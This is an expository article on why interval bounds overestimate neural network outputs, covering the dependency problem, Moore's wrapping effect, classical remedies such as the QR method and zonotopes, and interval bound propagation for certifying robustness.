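# How interval bounds overestimate neural network outputs: the dependency problem and the wrapping effect

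## What interval bounds are and why they are too wide

Interval arithmetic computes with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. A calculation that would normally start from x = 1.5 starts from an interval such as [1, 2], and each step produces another interval. The final interval contains every result that a starting value in [1, 2] could produce. Mathematicians developed the method to control errors in numerical work. Researchers now also use it to bound a neural network's output when each input can vary within given limits.

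The true outputs always lie inside the computed bounds, but the bounds are often much too wide. Researchers who study interval methods identify two main causes, the dependency problem and the wrapping effect. Both appear even in examples small enough to check by hand.

Alefeld and Mayer (2000), in *Interval analysis*, trace interval bounds back to Archimedes, who bounded π between the areas of polygons drawn inside and outside a circle. The Japanese scientist Teruo Sunaga later worked out the rules for intervals and how to use them to bound a function's range. Sunaga's paper drew little attention until Ramon Moore published the first book on interval analysis in the 1960s. That book grew out of a doctoral thesis on differential equations, which is why much of the theory concerns systems that change over time.

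### Computing with intervals

For two intervals [p, q] and [s, t], the four basic operations are:

- addition: [p + s, q + t]
- subtraction: [p − t, q − s]
- multiplication: from the smallest to the largest of the products ps, pt, qs and qt
- division: multiplication by [1/t, 1/s], allowed only if [s, t] does not contain zero

Subtraction pairs the lower endpoint of each interval with the upper endpoint of the other, because a difference is smallest when the first number is as small as possible and the second as large as possible. Each rule gives exactly the set of results that two numbers can produce if they vary independently within their intervals, as Kearfott notes at the start of *Interval Computations*. The rules also preserve inclusion, so widening an input interval never removes a value from the result.

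Replacing the variables in any formula built from these operations and standard functions with intervals therefore gives a result that contains the formula's whole range over those intervals. Alefeld and Mayer write that nearly all applications of the method rely on this property. The calculation needs only the endpoints of the inputs, without sampling or derivatives.

Computers have to round interval endpoints, and ordinary rounding could move an endpoint inwards and exclude a true value. Interval software therefore rounds outwards, taking each lower endpoint down to a machine number and each upper endpoint up to one. *InTAct* (2025), a method for training one network on a series of tasks, omits outward rounding on the grounds that such errors are negligible beside the noise in a network's activations. That seems reasonable for a training method, but it gives up the strict guarantee that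 the interval contains every true value. Even with outward rounding, the guarantee is for the network as a mathematical function in exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that it may not hold for the deployed network, which computes in floating point.

### Bounding a network layer by layer

A feedforward neural network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. An affine layer maps its input x to Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector called the bias. An activation function then acts on each coordinate separately. Common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged; the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number t to a value between 0 and 1; and tanh, a similar S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. All three are monotone because they never decrease as their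 input grows.

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, applies interval arithmetic to such a network one layer at a time. It starts from a box, which is a product of intervals, one per input coordinate, and computes a new box after every layer from the box before it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write a box as a centre c and a vector r of radii, so that coordinate j runs from c_j − r_j to c_j + r_j. An affine layer then acts on the two parts separately:

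- new centre: Wc + b
- new radius: |W|r, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value

The absolute values come from finding the worst corner of the box. Output i is highest when each input j is at the top of its interval if the weight W_ij is positive and at the bottom if it is negative. Each input then raises the output by |W_ij| r_j above its value at the centre, and these contributions add up. Monotone activations are simpler, because their bounds are just their values at the lower and upper endpoints. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice, which explains much of its appeal.

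A pair of expressions from Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, makes a convenient miniature layer. Three inputs x, y and z each lie in [−1, 1], so the centre is (0, 0, 0) and every radius is 1. Two neurons compute

A = 1 + x + 2y and B = 1 − x − 2y + z.

Under these rules, A has a centre of 1 and a radius of 1 + 2 = 3, so its interval is [−2, 4]. B has the same centre and a radius of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so its interval is [−3, 5]. Applying a ReLU to A would change its interval to [0, 4].

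These intervals are exact. A reaches 4 at x = y = 1, and B reaches 5 at x = y = −1 and z = 1. This follows from a theorem of Moore's, which Alefeld and Mayer restate: interval evaluation gives the exact range of a continuous function if each variable occurs at most once in its formula. Each input coordinate enters each output of an affine layer exactly once, as *InTAct* notes in defence of its own bounds. A monotone activation takes its extreme values at the interval's endpoints, so it keeps an exact interval exact. Hence every neuron in the first hidden layer gets an exact interval.

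When a box is multiplied by a matrix, the interval bounds are exact for each coordinate taken alone. Alefeld and Mayer point out that the resulting box is the smallest one containing all the true results, but that it is normally larger than the set of those results.

### The dependency problem

The simplest example of overestimation is x − x, which always equals 0. But for x in [0, 1], the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], because it covers every pair of numbers from the two intervals, including the impossible pair in which the first x is 1 and the second is 0. Interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of a variable as independent, and the resulting overestimation is called the dependency problem.

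Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, give the less trivial example of x/(1 + x), which rises from 1/2 to 2/3 on [1, 2]. Interval arithmetic divides [1, 2] by [2, 3] and returns [1/3, 1]. The upper limit of 1 is reached only if x equals 2 in the numerator and 1 in the denominator. Rewriting the function as 1 − 1/(1 + x) leaves a single x in the formula, so Moore's theorem applies. The denominator lies in [2, 3], its reciprocal in [1/3, 1/2], and the result in [1/2, 2/3], which is the true range.

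The same example applies to networks, because substituting x = e^t turns x/(1 + x) into the sigmoid. A program that evaluated the sigmoid as e^t/(1 + e^t), one operation at a time, would produce all of this excess, whereas applying the sigmoid to both endpoints produces none.

A natural measure of overestimation is the excess width, which is the width of the computed interval minus the width of the true range. In *Taylor forms*, Neumaier (2002) prefers the percentage by which the computed width exceeds the true width. The percentage is easier to compare across problems of different scale, but it is undefined when the true range is a single point. The table also includes Kearfott's example, x(x − 1), and the output of a second layer that sums the neurons A and B.

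| Formula | Inputs | Computed | True range | Excess width | Relative excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − x | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | 0 only | 2 | undefined |
| x/(1 + x) | [1, 2] | [1/3, 1] | [1/2, 2/3] | 1/2 | 300% |
| x(x − 1) | [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | [−1/4, 0] | 3/4 | 300% |
| A + B | [−1, 1] each | [−5, 9] | [1, 3] | 12 | 600% |

Completing the square removes the overestimation in Kearfott's example, provided that the software treats squaring as one operation, because (x − 1/2)² − 1/4 contains x only once and gives [−1/4, 0]. In the sum A + B, the terms x and 2y cancel and leave 2 + z, but IBP has already replaced A and B by intervals, so it adds a radius of 3 to a radius of 4.

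Neumaier uses a separate term, cancellation, for this kind of overestimation. It occurs when an addition or subtraction produces a result much smaller than its inputs, because the widths of the intervals add even when the numbers themselves offset each other.

Alefeld and Mayer concede that few formulas can be rewritten so that each variable occurs only once. This is especially unlikely to be possible for a fully connected network, since each input feeds every neuron in the first layer and each of those feeds every neuron in the next. Rewriting can still narrow the bounds, because interval multiplication obeys only a weakened distributive law, under which a(b + c) is never wider than ab + ac and may be much narrower. With a = [−1, 1], b = 1 and c = −1, the factored form gives 0 and the expanded form gives [−2, 2].

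Splitting the input into smaller intervals also reduces the overestimation. On each half of [0, 1], x − x evaluates to [−1/2, 1/2], so the excess width drops from 2 to 1. Under mild conditions, the error shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the input. Extra digits of precision do not reduce this error. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026), which uses outward-rounded arithmetic to certify payments computed from a network, distinguishes higher precision, which reduces rounding error, from subdivision, which reduces overestimation from dependency.

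### The wrapping effect and a dispute over terms

The wrapping effect is the overestimation that results when a method encloses a non-box intermediate set in a box and uses that box in later steps. As Kearfott explains, a map generally does not send a box to a box, so the box around the image includes points that no input produces. If a computation repeats this at every step, the excess can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

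Neher and colleagues illustrate the wrapping effect with a square rotated by 45 degrees. Their map sends (x, y) to (√2/2)(x + y, y − x), where x and y both range over [0, √2]. The true image is a tilted square of area 2, but interval arithmetic returns the upright box [0, 2] × [−1, 1], of area 4. They list wrapping as a second source of overestimation and state that dependency does not cause the doubling. The formulas support this, since x and y each appear only once in each coordinate.

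Neumaier's *Taylor forms* defines wrapping differently, as the overestimation that comes from depth, meaning long chains of nested operations that depend on only a few variables. When the result of such a chain is written as a single formula, each of these variables appears many times. On this account, wrapping and cancellation are both special forms of dependence.

The two positions conflict less than their wording suggests because they concern different objects. Neher and colleagues consider a set in the plane after one step, while Neumaier considers the range of an expression, which is an interval on a line. After one step, the box around the tilted square gives the exact interval for each coordinate but loses the relation between them. This loss causes excess width only when a later operation combines the coordinates, and by then the formula for the result, written in terms of the original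 inputs, contains repeated variables.

A layered network does this, so both descriptions fit it. Written as one formula, A + B is 1 + x + 2y + 1 − x − 2y + z, which contains x and y twice with opposite signs, so dependency explains the result [−5, 9]. Geometrically, the pairs (A, B) that can occur fill a slanted parallelogram of area 12, and IBP wraps it in the box [−2, 4] × [−3, 5], of area 48. The upper bound of 9 comes from the corner where A = 4 and B = 5. No input reaches that corner, because when A is 4, B is at most −1 and the sum is at most 3. The excess width is 12 under either description.

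*Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* gives a similar example with ReLU neurons. Interval arithmetic bounds the output of a small network by [0, 5], but the upper limit would require one neuron to equal 5 while another equals 6, and no permitted input produces both values. The paper attributes the overestimate mainly to dependency and warns that it can become unmanageable as layers are added. Krukowski and colleagues call this kind of growth over layers wrapping. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) combines the two explanations without using either name. IBP ignores the dependencies between a layer's inputs, and passing the resulting bounds through further layers increases the overestimation.

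*Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) uses the term wrapping more loosely, to mean the growth of an interval's radius as functions are composed. A layer that stretches its inputs also widens the true range, so only the growth beyond that widening is overestimation.

Describing the overestimation as dependency tends to lead people to keep formulas symbolic so that repeated variables can cancel, while describing it as wrapping tends to lead them to look for a shape that fits better than a box.

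### True properties that the bounds fail to prove

Overestimation never makes an interval bound false, but it can leave a true statement unproved. In the standard vocabulary, set out by Szász and colleagues, a verifier is an algorithm that answers true, false or unknown to a question about a network. It is sound if the property holds whenever it answers true, and complete if it answers true whenever the property holds. IBP is sound for the network in exact arithmetic, but it is not complete because its bounds are too wide.

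Interval bounds are usually tested by using them to prove that image classifiers are robust. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest. It is robust at a given image if changing each pixel by at most ε never changes which class it picks. To prove this, Gowal and colleagues compute an upper bound on each other class's score minus the true class's score. If this bound is below zero for every other class, the classifier is robust at that image. A bound above zero is inconclusive, because the network may be vulnerable or the interval may be too wide.

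IBP can fail to prove that a classifier is robust even when the network has only one hidden neuron. Let the neuron's value h lie in [0, 1], let the true class have the score 3h + 1, and let the only rival have the score 3h. The true class wins by exactly 1 for every h, so the classifier is robust. IBP bounds the two scores separately, by [1, 4] and [0, 3], so it must allow for a rival score of 3 and a true-class score of 1. Its upper bound on the rival's score minus the true class's score is therefore +2, and the proof fails. Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss by merging the subtraction into the last affine layer. The difference then becomes (3 − 3)h − 1 = −1, and the proof succeeds. The merger removes only the excess that the final layer would have added, because any excess from earlier layers is already in the interval for h.

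This earlier excess is usually enough to stop IBP from certifying networks that have had ordinary training, and Krukowski and colleagues report that the method ultimately fails on them. Gowal and colleagues agree that the bounds can be quite weak for general networks, but show that training can adapt a network to them. By including the IBP bound in the training objective, they reduced the verified error rate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 2.23% at ε = 0.1, from a previous best of 3.67%. This rate is the share of test images for which the method cannot prove that the network's answer is correct and stable. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, it was still 67.96% at ε = 8/255. That figure includes both real mistakes and missing proofs, without separating them. Special training also does not help someone who has to verify an existing network.

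Safety properties of control systems run into the same obstacle. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, want to prove that a system under a neural controller is contracting, which means that nearby trajectories draw together at an exponential rate. The proof requires a certain quantity never to be positive. In their one-dimensional example it depends on three numbers: m in [0.5, 1], v in [−2, −1.5] and j in [−1, 1]. Two algebraically equal formulas describe it:

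- expanded: 2m²j + 2mv + m²
- factored: 2m(v + m(j + 0.5))

Interval arithmetic bounds the expanded formula by [−5.75, 1.5] and the factored one by [−5, 0], which is the true range. The system is contracting for every permitted combination of m, v and j, but interval arithmetic can prove this only with the factored formula.

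## A rotating square: Moore's wrapping effect and its classical remedies

Rewriting a formula can remove overestimation that comes from dependency, as it did in the contraction example. It cannot narrow the box around a tilted square, because the interval for each coordinate is already exact. In 1965 Moore noticed how this kind of excess builds up when a computation draws a new box at every step. The classical example, which Neher and colleagues take from Moore's book, is a pair of differential equations:

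u1' = u2 and u2' = −u1.

Their solutions travel in circles around the origin at one radian per unit of time. A square of starting points, such as [0, 0.1] × [1, 1.1], therefore rotates without changing size or shape and returns to its starting position after 2π units of time.

### Why smaller steps make the bounds worse

Moore's solver advances in short time steps. In each step it searches for a coarse box guaranteed to contain every solution throughout the step. It uses that box to bound the error of a Taylor polynomial, which gives a tighter box for the end of the step. The next step starts from that tighter box. According to *A Novel Approach to Initial Value Problems* (Zhang and Yap, 2025), all validated solvers (those with guaranteed bounds) appear to follow this two-part pattern.

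Suppose that the Taylor polynomial is exact, so that boxing is the only source of excess. A step of length h moves the point (u1, u2) to

(cos h · u1 + sin h · u2, −sin h · u1 + cos h · u2).

If both coordinates have radius r and h is at most 90 degrees, both new coordinates have radius (cos h + sin h)r. At 45 degrees the factor is √2. Eight such steps complete a revolution and multiply the width by (√2)^8 = 16. The square of side 0.1 ends up in a box of side 1.6, although the true square again fits its original box exactly.

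| Step | Steps per revolution | Growth in width per revolution |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4 | 1 |
| 45° | 8 | 16 |
| 30° | 12 | 42 |
| 10° | 36 | 199 |
| 1° | 360 | 480 |
| towards 0° | towards infinity | towards 535 |

The last row follows from the identity (cos h + sin h)² = 1 + sin 2h. A revolution in steps of h radians therefore multiplies the width by (1 + sin 2h)^(π/h). As h approaches 0, this factor tends to e^(2π), which is about 535.

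An ordinary Taylor method becomes more accurate with smaller steps because the error in each step falls faster than the number of steps rises. With boxing, however, the growth factor is about 1 + h for small h, so halving the step halves the excess that each box adds but doubles the number of boxes. The excess also compounds more often, which makes the final box larger.

Steps of 90 degrees add no overestimation because the square is upright at the end of each one, but they are too long for Moore's solver. Its coarse box must contain every point u + sf(v), where u is in the starting box, s is between 0 and the step size h, v is in the coarse box and f is the right-hand side of the equation. For this rotation, no box of positive width meets that condition unless h is below one radian, or about 57 degrees.

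Dependency can widen the bounds further. If the solver adds the terms of the Taylor series as separate intervals, u occurs in every term and nothing cancels. The width then grows by a factor of about e^h per step instead of cos h + sin h, so each revolution multiplies it by about 535 whatever the step size. Collecting the terms into a single matrix before applying it to the box removes this extra growth. For nonlinear equations, solvers do something similar with a centred form, which expands the function around the middle of the box.

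Wrapping can matter even when the initial set is a single point. Rump (1999), in *Verified Solution of Large Linear and Nonlinear Systems*, starts from the exact number 1 and repeatedly multiplies it by a complex number that rotates it by 45 degrees. The only uncertainty comes from rounding. A hundred multiplications increase the width by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15 (Rump's text has 10^16), enough to move an error from the sixteenth digit to the first or second.

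### Comparing the powers of A with the powers of |A|

The same analysis works for any linear recurrence y(t+1) = Ay(t), where A is a fixed matrix. Let the starting box have radius vector r. After t steps, the true set is the image of that box under A^t. The smallest box that contains it, called the optimal box, has radius |A^t|r. A solver that computes a new box at every step multiplies the radius by |A| each time, so its box has radius |A|^t r after t steps.

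In |A^t|, positive and negative contributions can cancel during the multiplication because the absolute values come afterward. Taking the absolute values first, as in |A|^t, prevents this cancellation.

Over many steps, the spectral radius ρ of the matrix in each expression determines how fast that expression grows. It is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches certain directions. The true set grows roughly like ρ(A)^t and the computed box like ρ(|A|)^t, which is never slower. For a rotation by h, ρ(A) is 1 and ρ(|A|) is cos h + sin h. The two radii are equal if A has no negative entries or is triangular.

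Neumaier derives the growth of the box from the theorem that a nonnegative matrix always has a nonnegative eigenvector whose eigenvalue is the spectral radius. A box whose radii are proportional to that vector therefore grows by exactly ρ(|A|) at every step, and any box that contains it grows at least as fast. For an error of 10^(−16) to grow to at most 0.01 over 1,000 steps, ρ(|A|) must not exceed about 1.033, a limit that a rotation of two degrees per step already exceeds.

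Neumaier's own example is the matrix A with rows (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7). It has eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, so ρ(A) = 2, whereas ρ(|A|) = 10. A starting box with both radii equal to 1 shows the difference quickly:

| Steps | Larger radius of the optimal box | Radius of the box computed step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 26 | 100 |
| 5 | 224 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 7,168 | 10,000,000,000 |

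The two radii agree in the first row because a single step is exact for each coordinate. After that, the computed radius grows by a factor of 10 per step, while the true radius's growth settles to a factor of 2 per step.

The matrix describes a nonlinear system near an unstable equilibrium, in time steps of about 0.46. Neumaier starts with an uncertainty of about 10^(−15) and shows that the linear approximation remains good for 35 steps, but the boxes are about one unit wide after only 15 steps.

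Interval bounds can also blow up when the system itself is stable. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) points out that the iteration x(n+1) = Ax(n) + b converges in ordinary arithmetic if ρ(A) is below 1, but may diverge in interval arithmetic if ρ(|A|) is above 1. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees combined with a 10% shrinkage has ρ(A) = 0.9 and ρ(|A|) of about 1.27. After 50 steps, a square of radius 1 has shrunk to a radius of about 0.005, while its computed box has a radius of about 173,000.

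If A is known exactly and nothing else enters the calculation, we can avoid repeated wrapping by computing A^t first and applying it to the starting box once. Real solvers cannot rely on this alone, because every step adds new errors from rounding and from the Taylor approximation, and later steps have to carry those errors forward too. The classical remedies carry them in something other than an upright box.

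### Parallelepipeds

A linear map turns a box into a parallelepiped, the slanted counterpart of a box (a parallelogram, in two dimensions). The parallelepiped method keeps that shape. It describes the current set as a centre c plus all the vectors Py, where P is a matrix and y ranges over a box of radius r around zero. The columns of P act as slanted axes. If e is the radius vector of the new error, one step works as follows:

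1. Move the centre c to Ac, corrected by the midpoint of the new error.
2. Replace P by AP, so that the axes move with the set.
3. Express the error box in the new axes by multiplying it by the inverse of the new P, and add the resulting radius to r.

The old radius r passes through unchanged. Only the new error, which is usually tiny, gets wrapped, and only once. In Moore's example P is always a rotation, so converting an error to the new axes enlarges it by at most √2. A thousand steps therefore add at most 1,000 × √2 × e to the radius, whereas the direct method would multiply the radius at every step.

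The method depends on the inverse of P, which causes trouble with Neumaier's matrix. The matrix stretches one direction by 2 and shrinks another by half, while leaving areas unchanged. After ten steps the original square has become a parallelogram thousands of units long and correspondingly thin. The next error box is still a small upright square, and a parallelogram with sides parallel to those of the thin one must be enormously long to contain it. For an error of radius e in both coordinates, the added parallelogram extends about 47 million times e along an ordinary coordinate axis. This extent roughly quadruples with every further step.

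A matrix like this P is ill-conditioned. It stretches some directions far more than others and is close to having no inverse. Neher and colleagues report that the parallelepiped method works well only if all eigenvalues of the step matrix have the same magnitude. Otherwise it eventually breaks down, either because the excess becomes too large or because the computer can no longer invert P with guaranteed bounds. They regard breakdown as the normal outcome.

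### Lohner's QR method

In the 1980s, Rudolf Lohner addressed this by keeping the axes at right angles. Any invertible matrix can be written as QR, where Q is orthogonal (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and R is upper triangular (zero below the diagonal). At each step, Lohner's method factorises AP as QR and uses the columns of Q as the new axes, so the enclosure is a rotated box. Q is easy to invert by swapping its rows and columns, and converting a new error to these axes doesn't change its length.

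Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher (2016), in *On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs*, show that one formula covers all these methods, with the choice of axes as the only difference. In terms of the radii, the three methods compute:

- direct method, with upright axes: |A|r + e
- parallelepiped method, with axes P_new = AP: r + |P_new^(−1)|e
- QR method, with axes Q from AP = QR: |R|r + |Q^T|e, where Q^T is Q with rows and columns swapped

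In practice, solvers also keep the initial uncertainty separate from the accumulated errors and carry it forward with its own matrix. This representation is called a doubleton.

Unlike the parallelepiped method, the QR method wraps the old set at every step, but it uses a rectangle rotated to align with the set. Lohner also sorts the edges by length before factorising, so that the longest edge of the rectangle lines up with the longest edge of the parallelepiped. When the parallelepiped's axes are ill-conditioned, the rectangle adds less excess area than the long, sharp spikes produced by the parallelepiped method.

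For Neumaier's matrix, even without sorting, the axes soon line up with the direction that A stretches and the direction perpendicular to it. Up to signs, R then has the rows (2, 10.1) and (0, 0.5). The entry 10.1 only adds a multiple of the second radius to the first, and the second radius halves at every step. Because R is triangular, its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, so taking absolute values leaves the spectral radius at 2. The enclosure is still too wide, but it grows at the true rate, a factor of 2 per step, instead of a factor of 10.

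Neumaier tested AWA, Lohner's program for the method, on a stable linear system with eigenvalues 0 and −8. It reached time 10 in 160 steps with bounds correct to about 14 digits, and the bounds then stayed the same up to time 1,000. At that step size ρ(|A|) is about 1.09, so using upright boxes would have magnified early rounding errors about a millionfold by time 10.

The other system was nonlinear, with periodic orbits that pass close to an unstable equilibrium. AWA kept its error below 0.01 for about 20 periods from one starting point, but for only about one period from a second point much nearer the equilibrium. Wrapping may not explain the whole difference, because true solutions that start close together also separate near the equilibrium.

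Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino proposed another compromise, the blunting method. It starts from the parallelepiped's edges and pushes them apart by adding to each edge a multiple, called the blunting factor, of the corresponding column of Q. Nedialkov and colleagues bound how much the inverse of the new axes can magnify an error. In two dimensions, their bound is 6 for a blunting factor of 1 and about a million for a factor of 0.001. When the eigenvalues have different magnitudes, they find that errors grow at a similar rate under blunting and the QR method.

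### Wrapping as an unstable method

Most early researchers on wrapping looked for shapes that fit the true set closely. Nedialkov and Jackson, in *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, instead treat wrapping as a question of stability. Numerical analysts call a method unstable if it amplifies errors from step to step when the equation itself does not. An interval method carries its error as a vector of radii, and the matrix that multiplies those radii at each step determines whether the method is stable. In the direct method that matrix is |A|, which can have a much larger spectral radius than A. Reducing the wrapping effect then means finding a scheme whose matrix has a smaller spectral radius.

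Nedialkov and Jackson (2001) observe in *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's* that the sequence of factorisations in Lohner's method is identical to simultaneous iteration, a standard way of computing eigenvalues. This lets them use eigenvalues in place of complicated geometry. If the eigenvalues of A all have different magnitudes, the diagonal of R converges to those magnitudes, and the spectral radius ρ(|R|) converges to ρ(A). The guaranteed error bound is then not much larger than that of the corresponding ordinary Taylor method.

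The result is weaker for complex eigenvalues, which come in pairs of equal magnitude. If such a pair dominates, R keeps oscillating and ρ(|R|) is at least ρ(A). Nedialkov and Jackson give examples in which the error normally stays close to that of the ordinary method, but they give no equally clean limit. The theory also assumes a linear equation with constant coefficients. Nedialkov and colleagues say they could not extend their later analysis to nonlinear or time-dependent systems. They defend the linear case as useful for screening methods, since a method that does badly on it will probably do badly elsewhere.

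Instability can also arise in one dimension, where every enclosure is an interval and there is no wrapping. For y' = λy with λ negative, all solutions decay to zero, but Nedialkov and Jackson prove that an interval Taylor method can produce widths that grow without limit. With a first-degree polynomial and a second-order error term, this happens if |1 + λh| + |λh|²/2 exceeds 1. The ordinary method is stable for |λ|h up to 2, but the interval version only up to about 1.24, because the bound on the Taylor error feeds back into the next step. Preventing this growth requires a shorter step or a different formula for the error term, since a better enclosure shape would not help.

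### Ellipsoids and zonotopes

An ellipsoid is a ball that a linear map has stretched and turned. Applying another linear map gives another ellipsoid, so this part of the step adds no excess. The smallest disc around Moore's square has √2 times the square's radius, and rotation leaves it unchanged. The factor of √2 therefore applies only once, while boxes can grow by up to 535 times per revolution. In m dimensions, enclosing a cube in a ball multiplies the radius by √m.

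Adding errors is harder because the sum of an ellipsoid and an error box is not an ellipsoid. The solver has to choose a new ellipsoid that contains the sum, and one that fits tightly in one direction may be loose in another. L. W. Jackson compared ellipsoidal bounds with interval bounds as early as 1968, but Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, still describes the geometry as complicated and hard to work with. A later solver by Neumaier and Fazal finds its ellipsoids by global optimisation. The prototype's bounds are not fully rigorous because it optimises heuristically, but Neumaier and Fazal expect that full rigour would change the numbers very little.

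Kühn's own remedy is to use zonotopes, which are shapes made by adding line segments together. Sweeping one segment along another gives a parallelogram, and sweeping that along a third gives a six-sided figure in the plane or a parallelepiped in space. A zonotope centered at zero consists of all sums s1·a1 + s2·a2 + … + sk·ak, where the vectors a1 to ak are fixed and each coefficient lies between −1 and 1. Boxes and parallelepipeds are zonotopes with as many segments as dimensions.

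Both operations in a linear step are exact for zonotopes, so nothing has to be wrapped. To apply a matrix, the solver multiplies each vector by it, and to add an error box, it appends the box's segments to the list. But the list grows at every step, and each new step multiplies the whole list, so the total work for n steps grows like n². For a long computation, the solver must shorten the list by replacing some segments with a box around them, which reintroduces wrapping.

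Kühn shows why always boxing the smallest part of a set fails, even though the excess from wrapping is proportional to the size of what is wrapped. Suppose that the solver keeps two groups of segments and at each step boxes the smaller group together with the new error. That group soon becomes the larger one, and the solver then boxes the other. On average it boxes each group every second step, and the excess grows exponentially, much as with plain boxes.

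Kühn's cascade reduction puts new errors into a small group, which the solver boxes at every step, while the large group moves forward exactly. The solver boxes the two groups together only when the small one has grown as large as the large one. It then stores the result as the new large group and empties the small one. As a result, it rarely boxes a large set. With more than two groups, the same rule applies at several levels, and errors pass from smaller groups to larger ones at longer and longer intervals.

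Kühn proves that, for m groups and n steps, the excess is at most a constant times exp(c·n^(1/m)), where c depends on m. For 1,000 steps, n^(1/m) is 1,000 with one group and 10 with three. Time per step and storage grow in proportion to m, and Kühn gives 3 to 15 as typical values of m. The proof requires the errors and the products of step matrices to stay bounded. It therefore covers Moore's rotation but not Neumaier's matrix, whose true set keeps growing.

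Kühn developed his zonotope method after finding a simple example in which the QR method overestimates exponentially. Nedialkov and colleagues acknowledge the example but still call the QR method the most successful general scheme so far. Their theory guarantees good behaviour only for a fixed matrix with eigenvalues of different magnitudes, so the example does not contradict it. Neumaier reviewed the available techniques in 2002 and thought Kühn's zonotopes were the most promising. Researchers have since applied affine arithmetic, which uses closely related shapes, to neural networks.

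Parallelepipeds, ellipsoids and zonotopes are all convex, meaning they contain the straight line between any two of their points. A nonlinear equation can bend a square into a crescent, and a convex enclosure must then also cover the hollow. Taylor models can follow the curve because they describe the set with polynomials.

### Long computations of other kinds

Because Moore found the effect in differential equations, most of the literature on it is about them. Lohner (2001), in *On the Ubiquity of the Wrapping Effect*, argues that it is far more widespread. Any recurrence that uses the interval vector from one step as input to the next can produce it. Neumaier credits Lohner with examples from difference equations and from automatic differentiation, which computes derivatives by applying the chain rule to each operation.

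Wrapping can also occur when solving a system of linear equations. Neumaier notes that the recurrence y(t+1) = Ay(t) + b, written out for all t at once, is a triangular system of linear equations. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, solves this system by repeating the recurrence step by step, so it produces the same wrapping.

Rump measured the effect on random matrices by carrying out every operation of Gaussian elimination in interval arithmetic and recording the radius of the last diagonal entry. The radius was about 1.7 × 10^(−13) for 10 unknowns, 8.3 × 10^(−5) for 40, and 0.028 for 50. At 60 unknowns the method broke down because every interval it could have divided by contained zero. None of these systems was especially sensitive to errors, and Rump attributes the failure to the sheer number of interval operations.

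Rump's remedy is to use far fewer interval operations. An ordinary floating-point calculation first finds an approximate inverse of the matrix, and multiplying the system by this inverse gives a matrix very close to the identity. The new matrix needs almost no elimination, so the radius from interval elimination stays near 10^(−14) even for 100 unknowns. The verified solver that Rump recommends skips interval elimination. It computes an approximate solution in floating point and uses intervals only at the end, to prove that a true solution lies within a small box around the approximate one.

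## Several affine layers in a row

Affine layers alone can make interval bounds useless. Without activation functions, a network is a chain of affine maps, which is itself a single affine map, so its true output range is easy to calculate. With ReLUs between the layers, calculating the smallest box around the outputs is intractable in general.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) worked out much of the theory for this case in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. They chose it partly because a ReLU network acts as an affine map when changes to the input are too small to switch any neuron on or off. The mathematics resembles that of Moore's rotating square, except that each layer has its own matrix and the number of coordinates can change between layers.

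### Two radii for one network

Suppose the input box has radius vector r and the two layers have matrices W1 and W2. As in the comparison of |A|^t with |A^t|, the layerwise box has radius |W2||W1|r and the optimal box has radius |W2W1|r. Both boxes have the same centre, so all the excess is in the radius.

The difference becomes clearer for one input j and one output i. Write w_kj for the weight from input j to hidden neuron k, and v_ik for the weight from that neuron to output i. The input reaches the output along one path through each hidden neuron, and the path through neuron k has weight v_ik·w_kj. The input's contribution to the output's radius is then:

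- in the optimal box: |Σ_k v_ik·w_kj| r_j
- in the layerwise box: Σ_k |v_ik·w_kj| r_j

Let the positive paths from input j add up to P and the negative ones to −N. Input j then contributes |P − N|·r_j to the radius of the optimal box and (P + N)·r_j to the radius of the layerwise box. The difference is 2·min(P, N)·r_j. Since a width is two radii, input j adds 4·min(P, N)·r_j to the excess width.

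The formula agrees with the excess width of 12 found for the sum A + B in the first section. In that sum, x reaches the output along paths of weight 1 and −1, y along paths of weight 2 and −2, and z along a single path, so the three inputs add 4, 8 and 0 to the excess width.

For a smaller example, let both W1 and W2 have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let x and y range over [−1, 1]. The first layer computes x + y and x − y. The second adds and subtracts these, which gives 2x and 2y, so the true range of each output is [−2, 2]. IBP bounds both x + y and x − y by [−2, 2] and then bounds both outputs by [−4, 4]. The first output could reach 4 only if x + y and x − y both equaled 2, but x + y equals 2 only at x = y = 1, where x − y is 0.

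Adding more layers with the same matrix gives the following radii:

| Layers | Optimal box | Layerwise box | Optimal divided by layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 1/32 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1/1,024 |

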